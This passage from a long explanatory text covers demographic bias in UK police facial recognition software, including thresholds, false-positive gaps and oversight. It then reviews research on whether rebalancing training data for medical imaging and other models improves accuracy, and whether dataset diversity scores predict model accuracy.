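A single threshold for everybody works like the single cutoff in the blood-marker example. The software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different Black women, so their false positive rate at 0.80 is about the same as that of White people at 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the false positives but creates a gap between groups in missed matches. At that setting, the software missed 2% of Asian volunteers, 9% of White volunteers and 13% of Black volunteers, including 17% of Black men.

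### Who ends up on the candidate list

A false positive affects the person in the database whom the software returns, and not the person in the probe image. These two people usually belong to the same group, but not always. The National Physical Laboratory therefore calculated who would come top of the list in false matches if police searched for each group in proportion to recent arrests. The next table sets its results, for a threshold of 0.7, beside each group's share of those arrests:

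| | Share of searches | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

If police ran equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would make up 37% of the false top candidates. The laboratory concludes, correctly, that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the software's bias. But the table still shows the bias, since Black women's share of the false candidates is nine times their share of the searches.

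These calculations still assume a database with equal numbers from the six groups. The real one is also about 105 times larger, and size matters because every extra face is another chance of a false match. If a comparison with a stranger has a chance p of passing the threshold, a search of N images has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p while the result is small. A threshold that gave no false positives among 180,000 images may well give some among 19 million.

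A larger database would not affect every group equally. If the real database has the same demographic mix as recent arrests, it has around 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and around 13 million of White men, over 400 times as many. White men would have far more potential lookalikes than in the test, which could narrow the gap or reverse it. The balanced database was the right choice for isolating the software's behaviour, but the results can't be used to predict false positive rates in actual police searches.

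### The police preference for a looser setting

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

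The documents quoted in the investigation don't establish how many of the lost matches were correct, which is the figure that matters most. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of true matches found by only 7 percentage points. If police images were as good as the test images, and the change in threshold was similar, nearly all the lost leads would have been false. But stills from security cameras are often blurred or taken from a bad angle, which also lowers the scores of true matches, so forces probably lost some correct matches.

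The Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The government's *Summary* puts the chance of finding a true match at the operational setting at over 99%. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach that rate, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range, where the gaps between groups are large. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

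The Home Office's main reply is that the software does not make the decisions. Trained people have always had to check its results, and the police have reissued the guidance reminding them to. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show whether human checks catch the errors.

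The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out. Its deputy commissioner calls this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The same volunteers, different software

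The replacement comes from another company, IDEMIA. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same photographs and almost the same database. IDEMIA's scores use a different scale. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, and the best false match in each search scored between 1,077 and 3,051. The two ranges don't overlap, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group.

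IDEMIA's software did make errors outside that range, which allows a comparison with Cognitec's at a similar overall rate:

| False positives | Cognitec at 0.80 | IDEMIA at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The differences in IDEMIA's column are small enough to be due to chance, but at much stricter settings the software missed Black women more often than Black men. With a threshold of 7,727, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men.

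The range of thresholds that gave perfect results may not exist in real use. Poor images lower the scores of true matches, and a larger database raises the score of the best false match, so true and false matches could have overlapping scores. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

A third product, from Corsight, does live recognition, comparing passers-by on camera with a watchlist of wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video of the volunteers making nearly 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 images, then scaled the false positive rates down to match more realistic watchlist sizes.

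At a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated error rate for Black women was 0.27%, or about 1 in 375. National police guidance suggests staying below 1 in 1,000, and the laboratory judged the software not equitable at this setting. With a watchlist of 1,800, it judged the same threshold equitable because the rate for Black women would be about 1 in 3,750. The smaller watchlist reduces errors for every group but does not make the software treat the groups more equally.

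The laboratory also judged the software equitable at 55, a threshold some forces have used, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But there were only seven false alerts, set off by three people, none of them White. One Black woman seems to have set off five. With so few errors, the test could detect only a very large gap between groups, so its result doesn't establish that the software is equitable at that threshold.

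### Is the training data to blame?

The main reason to suspect the training data is the pattern of errors. At a match threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women, but 9.9% for Black women. A training sample with plenty of men of every ethnicity and plenty of White women, but few Black women, could produce this pattern. A coverage test is designed to detect this kind of gap, which separate counts for sex and ethnicity would not show. But Cognitec's training data is closed, so nobody outside the company can run a coverage test or calculate a diversity index on it.

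The test gives little support to the most obvious rival explanation, poor photographs. All the volunteers were photographed under the same rules and at the same resolution, and the pictures were mostly good. Cameras can lose detail in darker skin, but that should have affected Black men too. IDEMIA's results are stronger evidence against this explanation, because its software should have shown a similar gap on the same pictures if bad pictures of Black women had been the whole cause.

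The make-up of the database can't explain the gap between ethnic groups either, because the laboratory balanced the database by ethnicity, but it may well explain the gap between age groups. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's false positive rate was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Only about a quarter of the custody images showed people over 40, and their ages spanned several decades, so an older volunteer had fewer people of a similar age to be mistaken for.

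Black women had the highest false positive rate with all three products, but each test used the same 60 Black women, and some of them may resemble people in the custody images. The three results are therefore not independent.

Better indirect evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs software from many developers on the same photographs. Its 2019 report on demographic effects found that most algorithms gave more false positives for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, often at least ten times as many. Several algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Picture quality can't explain this, because the photographs were the same. The most likely reason is that developers in China trained their algorithms on more East Asian faces.

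Still, the developer's country is only a stand-in for the training data, which NIST did not examine. A company with mostly East Asian customers would probably also test and tune its software on East Asian faces, which could also affect its accuracy. The result is not direct evidence about the Asian group in the British test, whose members are mainly of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin.

NIST's later results show that the gap can shrink. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024. The police database uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, released in 2020, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec says upgrades have significantly reduced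 bias, but it has also completely replaced the component that finds faces, so better training data is only one possible reason for the improvement.

Large relative gaps persist even in the best software. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, quotes a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system of March 2025. That system's false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Like the hundredfold ratio in Britain, this figure compares the worst group with one that has very few errors, and it doesn't show how common errors are in either group.

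On balance, the evidence suggests that the gap between ethnic groups comes from Cognitec's software rather than from the photographs or the database. Missing faces in the training sample are the most likely cause, though a poor face finder or a weak network could have contributed. Separating these causes would require training the same network on different mixes of faces, which only Cognitec could do for its own product.

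### Deployment and oversight

A year after the test results came out, police are still waiting for the general release of the replacement algorithm. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to try it out early in 2026. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), which the Home Office published in November, says forces will be able to adopt it "from next year". It also describes the new algorithm as proven to be "without bias", but the laboratory found no bias within one range of thresholds and statistically significant differences outside it.

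Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had spotted this problem in March. Its letter to the Home Secretary, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), asks whether police must keep to the unbiased settings and how many people they have arrested after a wrong identification. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. By the time it wrote the letter, the committee had heard allegations of several wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors, at least one of them since the test results came out.

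The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, it counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% under the stricter threshold, which suggests that forces are still using a looser one. Inspectors also found that some officers had relied on possible matches without enough further checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. The government relies mainly on human checks to counter the software's bias, so these failings matter more than any single error rate.

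Some errors begin with the custody images. Computer Weekly describes a review in Scotland which found that a sizeable portion of these images could not be searched by face, because a software fault had saved them too small and compression had degraded them further. Police can't find the people in those images by face, although those people also can't become false positives.

The government now plans a statutory framework, with a watchdog that could seek an injunction against forces that break the rules. Face recognition and similar tools would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's announcement contains no requirement for suppliers to disclose their training data. Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026) reports a warning from William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, that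 forces already struggle to judge what they are buying. Under the plans as announced, a force could learn how often a product wrongly returns Black women as matches without learning whether the supplier had trained it on enough images of them.

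## Does adding the missing group help? Experiments on chest X-rays and other data

Only Cognitec could retrain its own network on different mixes of faces, but any research team can run similar experiments on public medical images. As in *Biased Heritage*, the researchers change only who appears in the training set. This gives the strongest available evidence about cause and effect, though the results disagree more than one might expect.

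### Chest X-rays with one sex left out

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They used chest X-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and labelled for 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and collapsed lung. They trained the same network on sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease, so a difference in case numbers could not make one sex harder to diagnose.

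They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with balanced training. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and with a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

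Balanced training did about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. Larrazabal and colleagues conclude that diversity gives a model extra information. Another explanation also fits the result: the second half of an all-female training set may add little because the first half is enough for the network to learn most of what it can. Training on the first half alone would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

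### Why a second team found less

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, went back to the same two collections with a different design:

| | Larrazabal and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per patient | Any number | One, showing disease if possible |
| Models | One for all 14 conditions | One for each condition |
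| Disease rates | Same number of cases for each sex | Each sex keeps its own rate |
| Share of women | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 100% |
| Random splits | 20 | 10 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The first row matters because some NIH patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so a few people could dominate a training set. Repeat X-rays also seem to have worse labels. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and it tended to label "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the previous X-ray had shown disease.

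With this design, the mix of men and women mattered less consistently. For most combinations of disease and dataset, models didn't do better on whichever sex dominated the training set, as they should if the mix were the only cause of the gap between the sexes. In the NIH images, models recognised a collapsed lung better in men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, they did better on women.

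The two papers conflict less than this suggests, because a group's share of the training data can affect accuracy for that group without explaining the gap between groups. Suppose a model trained only on men has an AUC of 0.84 for men and 0.78 for women, while a model trained only on women has an AUC of 0.82 for men and 0.80 for women. Leaving out either sex lowers the AUC for that sex by 0.02, but the AUC is higher for men with both training sets. Weng and colleagues agree that the training mix has an effect, which is strong for some diseases.

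They also tested whether the gap arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs. When they cropped the lower two fifths off every X-ray, accuracy fell slightly for both sexes but the gap remained. They then trained models to detect collapsed lung on each collection and tested them on both. A large gap appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever collection the models were trained on. Something in the NIH data therefore makes one sex harder to diagnose, perhaps wrong labels or poorer images. When error is split into noise, bias and variance, that would count as noise, which more X-rays of women cannot reduce.

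Nobody has established which difference in design weakened the effect. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, deserves more attention as a possible cause. Both teams started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, and at a rate a thousand times lower, the new X-rays may have changed that network less.

### Skin lesions: sex and age

In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, using seven training sets of equal size that ranged from all men to all women. With 95% or more men, the network was clearly less accurate for women. Underrepresenting men had a much weaker effect. With 95% women, the network did equally well on both sexes, although only about 176 of the 3,528 training images came from men. The comparison used five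 random versions of each set and no significance tests.

Age gave a different result. Younger patients had the most accurate diagnoses under every training mix, including one weighted towards older people, and Raumanns and colleagues conclude that age bias does not depend on the distribution. Their age experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its training sets differed in size. The older-weighted set had 2,348 images, 35% of them from people over 80, while the evenly spread set had 4,120, with 20% from people over 80. Both sets therefore had about 820 images from people over 80, and the older-weighted set had a higher share of them only because it had far fewer images of everyone else.

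### How many examples should each group get?

Esther Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2021, which Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, restate and test:

error in a group = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term shrinks only when examples from that group are added, while the second shrinks when examples from any group are added. δ is the error that remains no matter how much data there is. The other symbols are constants that a developer estimates for each group by training models on many subsets of the data.

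Suppose group B makes up 10% of the population and group A the rest, and the developer can afford 1,000 examples. For both groups, let p and q be 1, σ² and τ² be 20, and δ be 5%. With 100 examples from B, the three terms for B are 20/100, 20/1,000 and 0.05, so its error is 27%. Other allocations give:

| B's share of the sample | Error in A | Error in B | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
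| 10% | 9.2% | 27% | 11.0% |
| 25% | 9.7% | 15% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 11.0% |

The lowest average comes at 25%, which is two and a half times B's share of the population but only half of an equal split. At this point, swapping one example from A for one from B no longer changes the average. When p is the same for both groups, calculus gives the best ratio:

n_A / n_B = (share of A × σ²_A / (share of B × σ²_B))^(1/(p+1))

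In the example this is √9, or 3. The terms in n and δ drop out because the split between A and B doesn't affect them. A developer who cares most about the worst-served group should choose 50%, which removes the gap and leaves the average no worse than it would be with a sample that matches the population's proportions.

The recommendation depends on σ, which measures how much a group needs examples of its own and can be hard to estimate. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the formula to chest X-rays, σ for one sex was 278, with a standard deviation of 647. They think this happened because some groups in their data did not improve at all with a larger share of the training data, so there was no curve to fit, whereas all of Rolf's groups had improved. The formula also gives an infinite error for any group with no examples unless σ is zero, so it can't describe what happens when a group is missing.

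### Eleven training sets for every attribute

Alloula and colleagues therefore measured the effect more simply, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and since revised. They took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on new examples. For each attribute, they made eleven fine-tuning sets of the same size, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

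The researchers used four datasets: chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, used to detect fluid around the lungs; skin lesions from HAM10000; online comments from Civil Comments, classified as toxic or not; and handwritten digits, classified as odd or even. For the first three, they tried five to eleven ways of dividing the data, with nine training runs for each mix. They then fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy, calculated with equal weight for positive and negative cases.

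The slope of that line is the gain in accuracy as a group goes from 0% to 100% of the fine-tuning set. This selection gives the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups:

| Dataset | Attribute | Fine-tuning the whole network | Fine-tuning the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
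| | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| | Random split | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Part of the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mentions race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| | Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The random splits show how much of this could be noise, since membership of a random group cannot matter. For skin lesions and comments, a slope of one point is indistinguishable from noise. The slope of 12.9 is certainly too large to be noise, and it was found when images were grouped by source, which no list of demographic groups would include. Sex made almost no difference to the chest X-ray models but a considerable difference to the skin-lesion models, so the effect of the same attribute can vary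 between datasets.

The small slopes in the table understate the damage a developer should expect from leaving a group out from the start. Even when a group made up 0% of the fine-tuning set, the model had already been trained on members of that group in the earlier round. When Alloula and colleagues ran a single round of training with different mixes, the model's loss changed about ten times as steeply as in last-layer fine-tuning.

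### Three explanations that don't travel

A developer would like to know in advance which groups will benefit. Common sense suggests three kinds: groups that were rare in the earlier training data, groups on which the model already does badly, and groups with very unequal numbers of positive and negative labels. Alloula and colleagues checked how strongly each property correlated with the slope of the loss:

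| Property of the group | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the earlier training data | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

A positive number in the first two rows means that rarer or worse-served groups gained more. Rarity was not a significant predictor anywhere, and some groups that made up less than 20% of the earlier data gained nothing from a larger share. Class imbalance was a significant predictor only for the comments.

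Poor starting accuracy is a better predictor than the paper's discussion implies. It was significant for both chest X-rays and comments, and failed only for skin lesions, where there were ten groups to compare. The explanations are also hard to separate in the comment data, because rarity and unequal labels occur together. Comments that mention sexual orientation make up 3% of the data, and 26% of them are toxic, compared with 11% of the rest.

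### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how the model represents each group. A network turns an image into an embedding, and its last layer turns the embedding into an answer. If sick men and sick women have similar embeddings, and healthy men and healthy women do too, a last layer that has learned from men should also work for women. If the embeddings differ, the last layer needs examples of both sexes. "Latent separation" is the distance between two groups' embeddings, measured among cases with the same label.

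The handwritten digits show the idea most clearly. Half were red and half green, and the model classified each as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the distance between red and green digits was about the same as between random groups. The distance between low digits (below 5) and high digits was roughly twice as large. Fine-tuning on one colour left accuracy on the other almost unchanged, but accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning set contained few of them. The groups were equally common, had equal proportions of odd and even digits, and started with equal accuracy, so none of the three usual explanations could have predicted the difference.

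In the real datasets too, groups with more separated embeddings were more sensitive to their share of the training data. The correlation between separation and sensitivity was between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch. X-ray view and scanner type generally separated the embeddings more than sex or race did.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a test on mammograms that deliberately gave some groups wrong labels. The effect on the model's embeddings depended on the group's size and on whether the network could tell the group apart from others, for example by the make of the scanner.

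Correlation alone doesn't show that separation causes sensitivity, so Alloula and colleagues tried to reduce the separation. During the earlier training, they added a penalty that pushed the two groups' average embeddings together. Measured separation fell by about 13%, and the slope of accuracy fell from 1 percentage point to zero. Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. These results support the hypothesis that separation causes sensitivity, but a model that has lost almost six percentage points of accuracy may have become less sensitive to its training data for other reasons.

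### What the theorem guarantees

The hypothesis has a mathematical basis when only the last layer changes. Take two models that share everything except their last layers, which have learned from sets with different shares of each group. Let ε be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two groups' embeddings, for either label, in the population used for testing. Then for each group

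difference in the models' accuracy on the group ≤ 2ε + difference in their overall accuracy

The proof takes three steps:

1. The people with a given label are a mixture of both groups. Neither group's embeddings can therefore be further than ε from those of everyone with that label.
2. The last layer divides the possible embeddings into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Its accuracy on sick patients is the proportion whose embeddings fall in the "yes" region. Total variation limits how far such a proportion can differ between two populations, so a model's accuracy on one group is within ε of its accuracy on everyone.
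3. This is true of both models, which gives 2ε. Their overall accuracies may also differ, which gives the last term.

If ε is 0.03 and the two models are 80% and 79% accurate overall, their accuracy on any group can differ by at most 7 percentage points.

The theorem assumes that the embeddings and the test population stay fixed, and that the fine-tuning sets differ only in the groups' shares. The proof doesn't use the last assumption, so the limit applies to any two last layers, however they were produced. It does require fixed embeddings, which can change when the whole network is fine-tuned, although Alloula and colleagues found that the separation between groups stayed roughly constant when they did this.

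The limit rules out a large effect when separation is low, but high separation does not guarantee one. The limit is also hard to calculate for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. Alloula and colleagues measured the distance in each dimension separately and took the average. This can underestimate the true distance because it misses differences in how the dimensions combine, just as checking age and sex separately missed that the sample of veterans and nurses contained no women over 60. Small samples inflate the estimate. With only 1,000 skin-lesion images for testing, even random groups seemed to be more than 0.25 apart, which would allow accuracy to change by over 50 points. The measured distance is therefore more useful for ranking attributes than for guaranteeing how much accuracy can change.

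### A test to run before collecting data

Alloula and colleagues also suggest using the distance between groups' embeddings to rank attributes. A developer passes labelled examples through the existing model, compares the groups' embeddings within each label, and collects balanced data first for the attributes with the largest distances. The distance between randomly split groups is a useful baseline. The rest of the budget can go towards more or better data in general.

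One study tested whether balancing the fine-tuning data helps two large chest X-ray models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on over a million images. The models' embeddings were most separated by view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the data by view or scanner type raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

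Unlike a diversity index, this test accounts for the model and the labels, so it can suggest which gaps are harmless. But it needs labelled examples from every group. If a group is missing altogether, there are no embeddings to compare, so the developer has to collect some examples to find out whether more would help. Alloula and colleagues also tested only yes/no tasks with two groups at a time, and they don't offer a way to calculate the best mix.

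### When rebalancing works

Many studies have found that balancing does help. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares two training sets for software that detects fake videos of people talking. Each set had 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, with the same number of people and the same mix of video generators. Detectors trained on the demographically balanced set were more accurate and had smaller gaps between groups, even though the other set was only mildly skewed, at 65.3% male and 39.7% White. For chest X-rays, Weng and colleagues cite a comparison of bias-reduction methods in which simple balancing still worked best.

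The studies disagree partly because they use "rebalancing" to mean different things. Alloula and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data. Rebalancing can also mean breaking a misleading link between group and label, and some of the successful studies addressed that problem. *Biased Heritage* found that such links did more harm than unequal shares for facial expressions, so a developer may gain a lot by removing them even where the shares hardly matter.

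The effect also depends on where the extra examples come from. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), Tan, Shen and Chen used records from 12 US hospitals with intensive-care units. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added up to 1,000 from another. Raising an ethnic group's share did not reliably improve accuracy for that group, nor did adding more of its members. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Each test used only 400 patients, so results for small groups are noisy, but the lack of a pattern held across many pairs of hospitals.

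The gap between the share of patients a model flagged and the share who had the outcome was a better guide. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model flags 25%, at least 15% of its answers for that group must be wrong. The relationship is therefore partly arithmetic, but it explains how extra data can do harm. Adding patients from a hospital with a much higher rate of the outcome can make the model flag too many people elsewhere. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining new data with calibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities to match observed rates.

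The best mix can also change as the dataset grows. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to detect diabetic eye disease and measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. With 100 diseased images for training, the model scored 0.74 when the images came from people of all ages and 0.68 when they came only from people aged 60 or over. With 400, it scored 0.83 either way. On chest X-rays, the effect of the mix shifted in opposite directions for two models as the number of cases grew. The exact scores deserve little weight because the error margins cover the choice of test patients but not random variation in training.

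These results do not support a fixed rule such as equal shares for every group, but Alloula and colleagues warn against using them to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. They advise developers to report the uncertainty in the distances, repeat the test in several experiments and ask experts in the field whether the result makes sense. Broad categories can also mislead, because a model that is insensitive to the balance of White and non-White patients may still need more examples of one ethnic group within the non-White category. A group whose share of the training data makes no difference still has to be in the test set, because the model may be inaccurate for that group even if more examples would not change its accuracy much.

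## Chest X-rays: do diversity scores predict accuracy?

A diversity score can help with choosing training data only if datasets with higher scores tend to produce better models. *Biased Heritage* tested this for the mix of people in face datasets. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) tested it for X-rays, mostly with scores that don't require a list of groups.

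Their data came from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain. They removed side views and unusable images, which left 108,076, and set aside a fifth of these for testing. They made five training sets from the rest: the full set, women only, men only, and one for each of the hospital's two scanners (Philips and Imaging Dynamics). They trained the same network on each set to detect a collapsed lung, using five different parts of the set in turn, and averaged the results. Only 306 of the 86,460 images in the full set showed a collapsed lung, so they weighted errors on those images more heavily.

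### Two scores made for image generators

Besides the Vendi Score, the study used two measures developed to judge computer-generated images. Both rely on Inception, a neural network that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score as an alternative to asking people whether generated pictures look real. Each picture should clearly show one thing, and the pictures together should show many different things. Inception answers each picture with a list of 1,000 probabilities, and the score combines these answers:

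Inception Score = exp(entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the answers)

If Inception labels half the pictures as cats and half as dogs, with complete certainty about each one, the first entropy is ln 2, the second is 0, and the score is 2. If it gives every picture a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, both entropies are ln 2 and the score is 1. The highest possible score is 1,000.

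None of Inception's 1,000 categories is a chest X-ray, so it is unclear what the score measures here. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, found problems even with ordinary photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Inception's most common predictions for these included "milk can" and "fox squirrel". The same photographs scored 9.7 with one version of the network and 10.9 with another, although the two versions were almost equally accurate.

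The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a dataset with a second one, the reference set. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it because the Inception Score never looks at real images. It uses Inception's embeddings:

FID = ‖m − m_ref‖² + Tr(C + C_ref − 2(C × C_ref)^½)

Here m is the average embedding, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings vary around that average. Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

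If the embedding is a single number, FID is the squared difference between the two sets' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose this number averages −1 for images from one scanner and +1 for images from the other, with a standard deviation of 0.75 for each. A reference set with equal numbers of images from both has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. A training set from only one scanner has an FID of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, and a training set with equal numbers from both has an FID of 0. Unlike a diversity index, FID can reveal a missing scanner even if nobody recorded which scanner produced each image, as long as the reference set includes both.

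Sourget and colleagues used their test images as the reference. The formula in their paper has a plus sign before the last term, which would give identical datasets a large distance. However, the low FID they report for the full set suggests that their software used the correct version.

### The set with the highest scores was nearly the worst

| Training set | Images | Collapsed lungs | Inception Score | Vendi Score on Inception embeddings | FID | AUC |
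|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 2.30 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 2.21 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 2.35 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 2.62 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 1.91 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The Philips images had the highest Inception and Vendi Scores, but models trained on them had an AUC of only 0.652. Models trained only on images of men did best overall and for each sex, with an AUC of 0.817 for men and 0.812 for women. Models trained only on images of women had an AUC of 0.759 for men and 0.771 for women.

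This seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who found that models did worse on whichever sex was missing from training. But they used equal numbers of cases from men and women, while PadChest provided 196 collapsed lungs from men for training and 110 from women. The men-only models' lead over models trained on the full set could easily be chance. With 77 collapsed lungs in the test images, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, although some of that error cancels when comparing two models on the same images.

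Sourget and colleagues compared each score's ranking of the five sets with the ranking by AUC. The rank correlation was 0.4 for the Inception Score, 0.1 for the Vendi Score on Inception embeddings and 0.7 for FID. A measure of how much the radiologists' reports differed in meaning had the highest correlation, 0.8, but its values for the five sets were all 0.52 after rounding.

Five sets are too few to separate these results from luck. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those give a correlation of 0.7 or more. The sets also overlap, since the full set contains the other four.

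The Vendi Score also depended heavily on how similarity was defined, a limitation that Friedman and Dieng acknowledge. The version based on raw pixels ranked the women's images first, the version based on the directions of edges in the images ranked the full set first, and only the version based on Inception ranked Philips first. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can get a high score, so a high score does not mean that the variety is useful for diagnosis.

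The full set contains every Philips image but has a lower Vendi Score than the Philips set because its other half, from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, is less varied. The combined score of two equally large sets is at least the geometric mean of their separate scores, here 4.9, and at most twice that, if the sets have nothing in common. The full set scored 5.24, close to the minimum, so the second scanner added very little variety by this measure.

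In a second experiment, Sourget and colleagues used handwritten digits that they had thinned, thickened, broken or swollen. The sets that combined plain digits with broken or swollen ones scored best on the Inception-based measures and had the highest AUC. But all nine training sets produced an AUC between 0.989 and 0.994, so there was hardly any difference in AUC to predict.

### Does the number of cases explain the results?

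The number of collapsed lungs in each set has a rank correlation of 0.5 with AUC. This count therefore predicts the AUC ranking better than the Inception Score or any version of the Vendi Score, but worse than FID.

Training set size plausibly explains the poor result with Imaging Dynamics, since 36 examples are very few for a network trained from scratch. It may also explain why men's images were more useful than women's. But it cannot explain the Philips result. The Philips set had 270 cases, more than the men's set and nearly as many as the full one, yet it produced a far lower AUC than either.

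### The scanner as a shortcut

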